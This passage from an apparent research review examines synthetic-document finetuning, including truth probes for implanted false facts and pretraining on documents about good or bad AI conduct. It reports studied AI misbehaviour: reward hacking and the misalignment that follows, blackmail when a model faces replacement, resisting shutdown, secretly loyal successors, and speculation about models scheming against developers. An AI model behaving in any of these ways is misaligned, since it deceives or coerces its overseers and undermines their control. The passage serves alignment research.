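A stricter test is whether any direction separates implanted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they implanted nothing. They fitted a linear probe, which they call an adversarial probe, to statements from 59 of the 60 topics, labelled by whether they are actually true, and tested it on the remaining topic. The training data includes other implanted falsehoods labelled as false, so the probe can use any trace that implanted falsehoods share.

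The two-number activations from earlier show how this works. Suppose ordinary true statements are at (1, 0) and ordinary false ones at (−1, 0), so a standard probe uses only the first number. SDF moves the cake claim to (1, −2), where the −2 is a mark shared by other implanted falsehoods. The standard probe classifies the claim as true. An adversarial probe can weight the two numbers by 2 and 1, with a threshold of 1. Truths then score 2, ordinary falsehoods −2 and the cake claim 0, so the probe classifies them all correctly.

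The implanted true facts are an important control. If they were also at (1, −2), the mark would show only that a claim came from synthetic documents, and no linear probe could separate implanted truths from implanted falsehoods. If an implanted falsehood were at (1, 0), it would be indistinguishable from a truth.

The adversarial probes caught the egregious and subtle claims, but missed three of the five events before the cutoff and all the events after it. The researchers then removed the implanted truths from the probes' training data, which let the probes also use signs of synthetic origin. These probes caught more of the events before the cutoff but still missed all those after it.

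Neither outcome establishes what the model believes. To see what an adversarial probe was using, the researchers broke its direction down into interpretable features. Some responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as hoped, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents use words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have caught some claims because the documents presented them as surprising, even if the model fully believed them.

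The missed claims are also weaker evidence than they seem. The model had no knowledge of the truth about events after its training cutoff, so a probe had none to detect. The three earlier events are stronger evidence, but an 8-billion-parameter model may have had little knowledge of them either.

### What happens to unrelated truths

If a few thousand documents can make a model represent one false claim as true, they might also make its representations of true and false statements less distinct. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a small study posted on a forum, tested this on two Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It used three egregious claims: the cake recipe, a dwarf planet discovered in 2024, and arithmetic whose results depend on location. A probe fitted on Spanish translations scored 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China",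 from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The table gives average scores for the larger model. Because of rounding, some gaps differ slightly from those calculated from the other columns.

| Training text | Documents or examples | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False: cake recipe | 40,000 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False: dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
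| False: arithmetic | 80,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Control: travel bookings | 80,000 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Control: assistant conversations | 80,000 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Control: mathematics problems | 80,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

In the smaller model, the gap fell from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79. Fitting a new probe after training didn't remove the effect, so rotation of the truth direction doesn't fully explain it.

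The study concludes that false facts in particular make truth less separable. The mathematics control seriously weakens this conclusion, because documents containing correct mathematics reduced the gap almost as much as the dwarf planet documents did. The post suggests that the change of subject may explain the mathematics result, but documents about one dwarf planet are also a large change of subject. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the loss of separability grew in step with the number of documents, so the amount of training might matter as much as the content.

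The samples are also small. If half of the 40 statements are true, a single true statement whose score fell from 1 to 0 would reduce the gap by 0.05, and the losses in the larger model range from 0.10 to 0.21. The study reports average scores but no AUROC, so we can't tell whether the probe made more errors or only gave less extreme scores. The two models also changed in different ways, with scores falling for true statements in the larger one and rising for false statements in the smaller one.

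The study also checked 20 related statements for each claim. In the larger model, the arithmetic claim raised the scores of related statements by 0.16. The cake claim's own score rose by 0.38, but the scores of its related statements barely changed. The claims generalised less than those Slocum and colleagues tested in the behaviour of a much larger model.

### Real and invented things

Sutradhar and Roger found a clearer loss with a different test, which uses the model's output instead of a probe. They asked Qwen3-8B whether various things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two words:

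$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}.$$

Reality separation is the average of $p(e)$ over 24 real things minus its average over 24 fictional ones, so 1 is perfect separation and 0 means the two averages are equal. In one set, the fictional things were inventions that no model could have read about, such as the mineral orrenite, which was paired with the real mineral olivine. The experiment compared the original model with 25 ordinary SDF models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact, and with a single model whose training documents each followed a tag that stated the false fact.

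| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 | 0.848 to 0.995 |
| Ordinary SDF | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 | 0.534 to 0.705 |
| SDF with a tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 | 0.755 to 0.916 |

After ordinary SDF, the models were as confident as before about real things but became much more willing to accept invented ones. They still recognised famous fiction such as Hogwarts, with a separation of 0.925, down from 0.992. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. A plausible explanation is that the documents describe unfamiliar things with complete confidence, which teaches a model that an unfamiliar name usually belongs to something real.

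The model trained with a tag lost much less, although its training data included nearly 500,000 documents about roughly 1,000 false facts. Perhaps the tag helped because it already gave the false claim, so the model could predict the document without changing its general knowledge as much. But the training data also differed in other ways. Sutradhar and Roger added some documents about true facts and many ordinary questions with the original model's own answers, partly to keep the model from changing when there was no tag. Those additions could account for some or all of the advantage.

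The tag did less well on their measure of how strongly words such as "false" surface in the middle layers. When they put simple false statements in the system prompt without a tag, about 1.74 of the ten words they decoded at each layer were of this kind in the original model, compared with 0.31 to 0.34 in the models trained with the tag. So the tag preserved most of the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, but the model's internal reaction to false statements in a prompt became much weaker.

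Together with the forum study, this makes it likely that SDF on a single false claim can affect how a model treats unrelated claims. Neither study establishes that falsehood is the cause, since any large, repetitive set of documents might have had the same effect. Mixing in web pages, which Slocum and colleagues do to stop the model from bringing up its new claim, might also protect truth representations, but neither study tested this.

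### Would true documents sharpen the same features?

The most useful experiment for a developer would be to train one model on documents that consistently assert truths and another on matching documents that assert falsehoods. If training on false documents makes a model's representations of truth less distinct, training on true ones might make them more distinct.

The closest thing to such a test is the forum study's control on truthful assistant conversations, where the gap rose from 0.88 to 0.89. This is one run, and with 40 statements the difference is far too small to interpret. Unlike SDF documents, the conversations also weren't written to assert facts from many angles. A gap of 0.88 leaves little room for improvement on easy statements, so a real benefit might not have shown up.

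Slocum and colleagues used their pipeline to implant 20 true facts and 20 false ones in the same model. That was the right design for their adversarial probe, but it can't isolate the effect of the true documents.

The benefit would probably be modest. A pretrained model already has a truth direction, and additional true text does not make that direction more useful for prediction, much as in the four-token corpus without falsehoods. True documents could still help by teaching facts that the model barely knows, but this would extend the representation to new facts without making it more general.

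A proper test would not cost much by the standards of pretraining research. At about $80 per fact, it would cost around $16,000 to generate documents for a hundred true facts that a model knows poorly and for a false version of each. Researchers would train one copy of the model on the true set, one on the false set, one on a mixture and one on ordinary web pages of the same length. They would then mainly test the copies on statements that none of the documents mention, including sycophantic lies. If the true set improved results only on the facts it covered, the model would have learned those facts without gaining a better general representation of truth. If the mixture did best on everything else, that would support the idea that a model needs to see true and false documents in contrast.

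Even a positive result would not show whether the model is honest, because SDF tends to change both what a model represents and what it asserts. To measure honesty, the researchers would also need to test the assistant when it has a reason to assert something it represents as false, such as when a user insists on the wrong answer.

### Can a probe show that a model believes something?

All these experiments face the objection that a position along a truth direction is not a belief. Smith and colleagues argue that attributing beliefs to current language models is difficult at best, and that the evidence may not determine a single right answer. Finetuning doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers still have to work out what the finetuned model believes. Their example is a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, which is probably carrying out a learned response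 without trying to make Alice believe anything. An SDF model could have a similar learned response to questions about cakes.

*How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* describes models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. On this view, the field's main obstacle is measurement.

Measuring belief depth is a reasonable reply because it replaces one yes-or-no question with many tests that a simple learned response should fail. Slocum and colleagues trained on English documents and got the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Adding up to ten distracting clauses to a question also made no difference. A reflex triggered by questions about cake would not easily explain these results or the estimates of maintenance budgets. The probe adds a different kind of evidence, which is useful but not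 conclusive by itself.

But the measures can disagree. Sutradhar and Roger compared the falsity signal for each of 80 false facts with how often their tagged model kept asserting that fact after two rebuttals. If both measured the same belief, the model should have given up facts with a stronger falsity signal more readily. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.26, so the signal did not predict which facts the model would keep asserting.

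The measures also become less trustworthy once someone trains on them. Sutradhar and Roger added a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded the model for acting on the false fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, in some cases close to those of ordinary SDF. As they acknowledge, the model could have learned to stop mentioning the source without believing the fact any more strongly. In one early run with too high a learning rate, the model got a perfect belief score after its reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing. The falsity signal is more credible here because the reward didn't depend on it.

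A developer who chose between pretraining mixtures by their truth-probe scores would face the same problem on a larger scale. Some mixtures would score well because they make the model more honest, and others because they suit the probe. To tell them apart, the developer would have to keep some tests out of the selection process.

### The cost of lying in training data

Some critics object to SDF because it deliberately deceives the model. Pretraining text inevitably contains lies and spam, but developers choose all of the finetuning data, which makes it one of the few channels through which they could reliably tell a model something. They might want to assure it that a situation is real, or that they will keep their side of an agreement. If a model learns that finetuning data contains planted falsehoods, it has a reason to doubt the true statements there as well.

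Defenders of the technique mostly accept this for widely deployed models. They would confine undisclosed falsehoods to research models. If a deployed model contained some falsehoods, they would tell it so without saying which ones. They compare this to a virology lecturer who announces on the first day that the course contains a few deliberate errors to hinder misuse. Students would probably still trust the lecturer about everything else.

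I find the line between research and deployment hard to hold, though.

Researchers learn most from a test when the model can't distinguish it from real use, so a deployed model would also have reason to suspect that it was a research model.

The available evidence suggests that current models don't react this way. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about SDF before implanting false facts in it, and the implanting worked as well as usual. Putting the article in the system prompt of a finished SDF model made no difference either. After training, models rated documents about their own implanted fact as more realistic than the original model had, and in some cases as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

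These results suggest, reassuringly, that knowing about the technique doesn't make a model distrust its training, but also that disclosure does little to help it find the planted falsehoods. Scale may not help with that either, since among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones believed implanted facts at least as firmly as the smaller ones. All of these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and a model that reasons more carefully about its own training might respond differently.

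Documents that assert truths avoid most of this objection, provided they don't present invented studies or experts as real. A developer who wants some false text for contrast could use falsehoods that people have already published, labeled with their sources, instead of writing new ones.

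## Synthetic documents about how AI systems behave

Developers also train models on documents about AI systems, whereas the implanted claims in the previous section were about things outside the model, such as cakes and planets. In these documents, an AI might report its own mistake or turn down a chance to deceive the people overseeing it. If post-training mostly selects an assistant from personas that a model has already learned, such documents could make an honest assistant easier to select.

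Synthetic documents could also counteract other training data about AI. Science fiction and AI safety research both describe many AI systems that lie, seek power and resist shutdown. A model that learns to associate this behavior with AI may behave the same way when acting as an AI assistant. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

### Good and bad AI conduct in pretraining

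Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They trained one model on the unfiltered text. For a second, they removed documents that matched a list of AI-related terms (about 9% of the pretraining documents and 8% of the midtraining ones) and replaced them with other documents from the same corpus. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

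The researchers first wrote the test, using Claude Opus 4.5 to turn articles, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety into 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and does the right thing, and about as many in which it does the wrong thing. The documents take forms such as research papers, news reports and film summaries, and they explain why the AI made its choice. The models wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions.

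The table shows the share of questions on which each model preferred the misaligned action. It includes models trained on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only during an extra billion tokens of training afterward.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
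| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned documents at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned documents at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

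Before post-training, aligned documents had a much larger effect than filtering, and the effect extended to the textbook questions. A model that picks at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% shows only a weak preference between the two kinds of action and doesn't mean that it misbehaves nearly half the time. The best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment comes from the models given misaligned documents late in training, because their scores are well above chance.

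The aligned documents lowered average performance on seven standard tests after post-training, from 49% to 45% in the model trained on them throughout and to 47% in the models trained on them late.

### How close the documents are to the test

The prompt for each document contained the test question, the action the AI should take, the one it should reject, and an instruction to paraphrase the two options instead of copying them. Each model that received synthetic documents throughout training therefore processed about 2 million tokens per article question, all supporting the same answer, so high scores on those questions partly reflect memorization.

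The textbook questions are a fairer test but still close to the training data. The same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar risks. In many of the published examples, the aligned option states a drawback in a clause starting with "even though", while the misaligned option includes an excuse starting with "since". A model trained on millions of documents about AI systems turning down tempting shortcuts could probably use such clues to pick the right option.

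The questions' purpose is also easy to recognize. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when prompted to answer as a misaligned AI would. A score on this test therefore measures which option a model associates with AI assistants, and is weaker evidence of what the model would do.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding less targeted text during midtraining. One set was classic fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. Another was stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Both were much less effective than the documents based on the test questions. They acknowledge that the documents' similarity to the questions may be the main reason for the difference, although many of the tokens in stories also go to plot and scenery.

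The test covers deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance, but the researchers combine all topics into one misalignment rate, so we can't tell how much the documents changed choices about honesty. Two of the questions show why a separate honesty score would also need careful interpretation. In one, an AI notices that confident answers earn more reward even when it is uncertain, and the aligned option is to express the uncertainty. A model can pick that option and still sound overconfident in its own answers. In the other, a user asks whether hidden instructions are influencing the AI's replies. The answer key counts disclosing them as aligned, but GPT-5.2 chose to keep them confidential, as its instructions in the scenario required.

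### What later training leaves in place

After identical post-training, the model trained on aligned documents throughout still had a clear advantage over the ordinary model, at 13% against 35%. With a prompt to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the figures were 9% and 34%. The difference remained after later finetuning on coding and multiple-choice questions.

The timing results are harder to interpret. After post-training, training on the aligned documents at the very end had worked almost as well as training on them throughout, and it used about a tenth as much synthetic text. Training on them only in midtraining worked clearly less well than either. The model trained on *misaligned* documents throughout ended up behaving better than the ordinary model, which Tice and colleagues compare to Li and colleagues' finding that 4chan text made toxicity easier to suppress. But the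 models trained on misaligned documents late ended up behaving worse than the ordinary one. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be noise.

The aligned documents did not reliably protect models against training on bad behaviour. When the researchers finetuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions for extreme sports, all four became broadly misaligned.

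When there are fewer synthetic documents, even harmless later training can remove their effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer examples. The comparison favours the documents because they contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

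The most demanding test used a larger model and more realistic evaluations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, a second copy on the misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training.

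On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most of the chat evaluations, the model trained on documents about good conduct did about as well as the one trained on documents about bad conduct, and neither did worse than the model trained without such documents. On tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

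One of the chat evaluations is probably the best measure of honesty in any of these studies. OpenAI selected real ChatGPT conversations that tended to elicit deception, had each model write the next reply, and used another model to check the reasoning behind that reply for signs of deception. Models trained on the aligned documents scored about the same as those trained on the misaligned ones. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made alignment more salient to the model, so that the topic mattered more than what the AI did in the documents. This would fit the idea that a model needs examples of bad behaviour to represent it clearly. The documents may also have made the models better at recognising tests, but OpenAI did not measure this.

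### Reflections in the assistant's own voice

Tice and colleagues' documents describe AI systems from the outside. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead added first-person comments in the assistant's voice to ordinary web pages throughout pretraining. They wrote a constitution that lists values in numbered articles, with one part on honesty. Another model then wrote the comments, which average 53 tokens and cite relevant articles. Each comment appears at a random point in a page and reflects on the page's text up to that point. It follows the same special token that later marks the assistant's turn in a conversation.

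About 10% of documents received a reflection. The annotated text consisted of everything a classifier had rated harmful, plus an equal amount of harmless text so that the assistant would not appear only beside harmful text. The reflections increased the number of training tokens by 0.55%.

The researchers first trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They compared adding reflections from the start of pretraining with adding them only in its final stage. They also trained two baselines without reflections, one of which did not learn from the harmful text either. All the models then had the same post-training, on conversations in which the assistant's answers also cited the constitution.

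In Minder and colleagues' early results, attempts to make the model comply with harmful requests succeeded 1.7% of the time when reflections had been present from the start. This was 63% lower than for the unfiltered baseline, which implies a baseline rate of about 4.6%. Including reflections from the start also worked better than adding them late. However, in the full paper, which uses more kinds of attack, adding them late worked at least as well against these attacks.

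Starting early mattered more for the models' values, but mostly at a larger scale. The researchers repeated the experiment with 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, and tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training data did not target. Compared with the unfiltered baseline, early reflections reduced risky choices by about 2 percentage points in the smaller models and 18 in the larger ones. Late reflections did not help in the larger models.

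The researchers also used the dilemmas to rank 16 values by how strongly each model favoured them. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that someone fabricated trial results for a life-saving drug. It can report this, which counts towards truthfulness, or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug, which counts towards care. The larger models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others put learning and creativity first. This is encouraging, but the researchers measured the probabilities that the models gave to each option, partly because such small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely. A preference for the truthful option in a dilemma doesn't show that a model's own statements agree with what it represents as true.

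To test whether values from pretraining reach the assistant, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the baseline, which had never been trained on them, never cited them.

This connection depended on post-training in a similar style. With standard post-training data, most of the improvement on the dilemmas disappeared. The voice of the reflections mattered too. On questions about the constitution, third-person reflections and plain summaries did little better than no reflections in the smaller models.

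The same format could be used to judge reliability. If an assistant interrupts a page about the Moon landing to point out an error, the model has to compare the page with what it knows to predict the interruption, much as it does when it predicts a label placed after a document. However, the classifier selected pages for harm, not falsehood, and nobody has tried reflections designed to assess truth.

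### Teaching a model its constitution

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution and on clearly fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. In one test, an AI that is about to be replaced can resort to blackmail by threatening to expose an affair. A large, well-constructed set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has used these techniques, along with other changes to safety training, in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards.

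They also found that models learned the constitution better from documents than from conversations with the same content, with better factual recall and less fabrication. They suggest that when a model learns a new fact from a conversation, it may learn that the fact is true, or it may learn that the assistant makes things up on this topic. A document teaches the fact without showing the assistant asserting something the model does not yet know. If this is right, developers who want honest assistants should generally introduce new facts in documents before using them in conversations.

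The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's result. But OpenAI used mathematics and code for training, while Kutasov and colleagues used environments that rewarded harmless behaviour. Their documents also explained more of the principles behind Claude's conduct.

Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". It had evidently learned some things about a character called Claude without fully adopting them as its own views. Documents that describe an honest assistant could have the same limited effect.

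*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) describes using documents to control what a model learns from finetuning examples. Before alignment finetuning, the model is trained on documents that explain how it should behave and why. Two models with identical finetuning can then develop different values if their documents gave different explanations. In Anthropic's tests, adding 41 million tokens of such documents worked better than finetuning alone at every scale from 1,250 to 80,000 finetuning examples.

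### When the documents made later training worse

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to use documents in this way and got the opposite of what they wanted. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learn to reward hack in reinforcement learning can become broadly misaligned. A known remedy is to state in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat on the tests, but the misalignment mostly does not spread to other behavior, much as when a model is trained on insecure code that the prompts asked for.

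If a model could learn the same lesson from documents beforehand, developers would not have to control the prompts in all later training. Jose and Stastny therefore trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. One document begins with a real case from 2016, when an AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points, and then describes a fictional later history in which such exploits became the basis of trustworthy AI.

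The model accepted the claim by every behavioural measure. It defended reward hacking in debates, applied the idea to related tasks, and approved of its own reward-hacking answers. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests until it cheated nearly every time.

Models that had read the documents became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without reading them. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without scored 0.25 to 0.36. The score combines ten measures, including how often the model deceives users unprompted, and the runs with documents were worse on all ten. Some of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents had already increased misaligned behaviour on a blackmail test. Leaving out that test did not change the overall pattern.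 Putting the permission in the prompt still worked, though one version of the prompt became unreliable in the model that had read the documents.

Jose and Stastny think it is easier to create a new association than to override an old one. To check that documents can affect later learning, they wrote 19,000 documents saying that AI systems that reward hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents judged actions this way much more often after reinforcement learning taught it to reward hack. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had this effect alone. By contrast, pretraining has probably already linked reward hacking with misalignment, and documents denying that link may have strengthened it by repeatedly discussing the two together. The researchers tested only one model and one training environment, and caution that more documents,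 or more specific ones, might work better.

Documents about honest AI would have a similar problem, because web text already links AI with deception. A developer could train a model to describe itself as honest, confirm with many questions that it does, and still find that it becomes deceptive after further training.

### What the studies leave unmeasured inside the model

None of these studies measured an internal representation of truth, deception or honesty. They relied on what the models chose or wrote, or on the probabilities they assigned. Minder and colleagues came closest when they removed the direction that governs refusals from their models' activations. The models with early reflections still did better than the others on values, but they lost more of their resistance to harmful requests. The researchers suggest that better-aligned models may represent harmful behaviour more sharply,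 which would make it easier to manipulate, but they did not test this.

Probes would be especially useful for the models in *Shallow Beliefs*, which described reward hacking as acceptable after training on the documents. They may have represented this as true, in which case they were honest, but the belief did not control what they learned next. Or they may have represented reward hacking as wrong while describing it as acceptable. Ying and colleagues' truth probes transferred to ethical statements, so applying a similar probe before the reinforcement learning could help distinguish these two cases.

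Documents about AI conduct might affect a model's representation of deception. Many of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents describe an AI that considers deceiving someone and decides against it. These could serve the same purpose as accounts of exposed frauds, and because they are about an AI, the resulting feature might be more likely to cover the assistant's own deception. But the documents contain no new evidence about cities or Spanish vocabulary, so they would probably change the truth direction for plain facts very little.

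Tice and colleagues have released their models and suggest that others probe them. Researchers could therefore compare truth and deception probes across models that differ mainly in their training data about AI, without pretraining new models.

### Could the documents backfire?

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a speculative forum post, argues that these documents could eventually make models distrust their developers. Language models are good at working out who wrote a text, and nothing else in the corpus mentions the people and events in these documents, so a capable model might recognise the documents as fabricated. It could then give them little weight, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models did with statements from an unreliable source.

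The post's larger concern is what the model might infer next. In many stories, children rebel when they discover that their parents have hidden the world from them. A model that notices both the fabricated documents and the gaps where developers removed text might identify with those children. It would then be more likely to scheme, and the developers might not notice, because the same documents had improved its scores when it was less capable.

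Some synthetic documents report invented events as fact, which is an awkward way to teach a model honesty. For example, one of Tice and colleagues' documents is a news report from San Francisco, dated July 2025, about an experiment at an invented laboratory called NovaAI, where an AI chose to make its reasoning easier for people to check.

Critics replied that no evidence supports the argument, and that a model without a good starting point seems more likely to resent its later training than a well-disposed model is to resent its earlier training. They also pointed out that Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents worked about equally well whether or not their sources were credible. The post's author answered that those experiments used about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, while alignment pretraining uses billions. The author added that implanted claims that contradict basic knowledge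 remain distinguishable inside the model.

Another reply is that a model has little situational awareness during pretraining, meaning knowledge of what it is and how its developers are training it. To resent the documents later, it would have to remember them in detail and single them out from all the other synthetic text it had read. By then, the documents would already have given post-training a better starting point. The author agrees about the lack of awareness, but suggests that the model may still represent real and synthetic documents differently, and that the assistant formed in post-training could draw on this difference. This seems possible, though it requires more steps than the original argument.

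Both sides favour telling the model what the documents are for. Slocum and colleagues' experiment with warning notices suggests that the documents would remain nearly as effective. Some existing methods avoid most of the deception. Kutasov and colleagues' stories are clearly fiction, and Minder and colleagues' reflections comment on real pages without inventing events. Developers could also give more weight to real documents that portray AI favourably, if enough exist.

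Claims about the model itself also differ from claims about cakes because training can make claims about the model true. The statement that an assistant admits its mistakes may be false when it is written but accurate by the time anyone uses the assistant. The developer can be open about this by describing the conduct as a goal.

Researchers could test this directly by training matched models on the same documents about AI conduct, with and without a statement of the documents' origin and purpose, and a third model on real documents of similar length. They could first check whether each model's activations separate the synthetic documents from real ones, and whether this gets easier as models grow. After post-training, they could tell each model something true that it cannot verify, such as that a situation is not a test, and compare how much each believes them. Because a model that distrusted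 its developers might hide this when asked, the researchers would also need a probe for whether the model represents their statement as true. They would need to validate the probe on models whose trust or distrust they had established in some other way.

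## Tracing truth representations and truthful answers back to training data

The experiments so far change the training data and then examine the model. Researchers can also work backwards from a finished model. They can estimate which documents led it to give a particular answer, count how often its training text mentioned a fact, or check copies saved during training to see when a truth direction appeared. These methods take far less compute than pretraining matched models, but they give weaker evidence about how a different data mixture would have changed the model.

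### How much one document matters

Data attribution aims to estimate how a model would behave if its training data had contained one more or one fewer copy of a document. Retraining the model would measure this directly, but nobody can retrain a large model once for each of several hundred million documents. Influence functions, which come from 1970s statistics, estimate the effect from the finished model.

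Suppose training on $N$ documents has found the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss. If we give a document $z$ a small extra weight ε, the best weights become

$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z, \theta).$$

Let $f$ be anything we can compute from the weights, such as the probability of a certain answer. As ε increases from zero, $f$ changes at the rate

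$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

The last term shows how the document pushes on each weight. $H$, the Hessian, measures how steeply the average loss rises as the weights move away from their best values, so $H^{-1}$ shrinks the push in directions where the loss rises steeply. The first term shows how much $f$ responds to each weight. Adding one copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing one corresponds to ε = −1/N.

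Consider a model with a single weight θ, which completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ and with "Sydney" otherwise. Of its 100 training documents, 80 say Canberra and 20 say Sydney, so training gives $p$ = 0.8. If $f$ is $p$ itself, then ∇f is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and $H$ happens to be 0.16 too. The loss gradient is −0.2 for a Canberra document and 0.8 for a Sydney document, so their influences are

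$$-0.16 \times \frac{1}{0.16} \times (-0.2) = 0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -0.16 \times \frac{1}{0.16} \times 0.8 = -0.8.$$

Another Canberra document should therefore raise $p$ by 0.2/100, to 0.802, and another Sydney document should instead lower it to 0.792. Retraining gives 81/101 and 80/101, which match these estimates to three decimal places.

The wrong documents each have four times the influence of the right ones, because the model already gives "Canberra" a high probability and another example of it changes the model little. Adding up influence scores is also a poor way to predict the effect of removing a group of documents. Removing all 80 Canberra documents would reduce $p$ to zero, but the sum of their scores predicts a fall of only 0.16. A developer deciding whether to drop a whole website therefore can't rely on the sum of its documents' scores.

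### Influence functions in large models

For a model with billions of weights, $H$ has billions of rows and columns. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters using EK-FAC, an approximation that handles each layer separately. They considered only the feed-forward layers and searched only a fraction of the pretraining text. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested EK-FAC on a tiny model and found that it gave the best trade-off between accuracy and computing time, but that its accuracy score fell from 0.612 to 0.523 when it used only the feed-forward layers.

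A deeper problem is that the formula assumes training ended at a single best set of weights. In practice, developers stop earlier, and many sets of weights would fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the estimate only as the effect of fitting the document slightly better while staying close to the finished model's weights and predictions. They expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. In the four-token experiments, the truth direction appeared abruptly, long after the model had memorised the facts. Influence scores from a final model might therefore reveal little about the documents that created such a direction.

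The method has been more informative about behaviour. In one test, Grosse and colleagues traced a reply in which an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Role-playing in general traced back mainly to examples or descriptions of similar behaviour, which suggests that the models were imitating it. This fits the persona account and gives some support to the worry that stories about deceptive AI teach deception, although Grosse and colleagues did not test this by retraining the model without those stories.

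They also found that a passage had almost no influence unless the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. The models that learned aliases in the finetuning experiments had the same weakness.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

The obvious way to make a model answer a question correctly is to train it on documents that state the answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether these documents influence its answer most. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text, then searched all 365 million passages for those that influenced its answers to 5,415 factual prompts.

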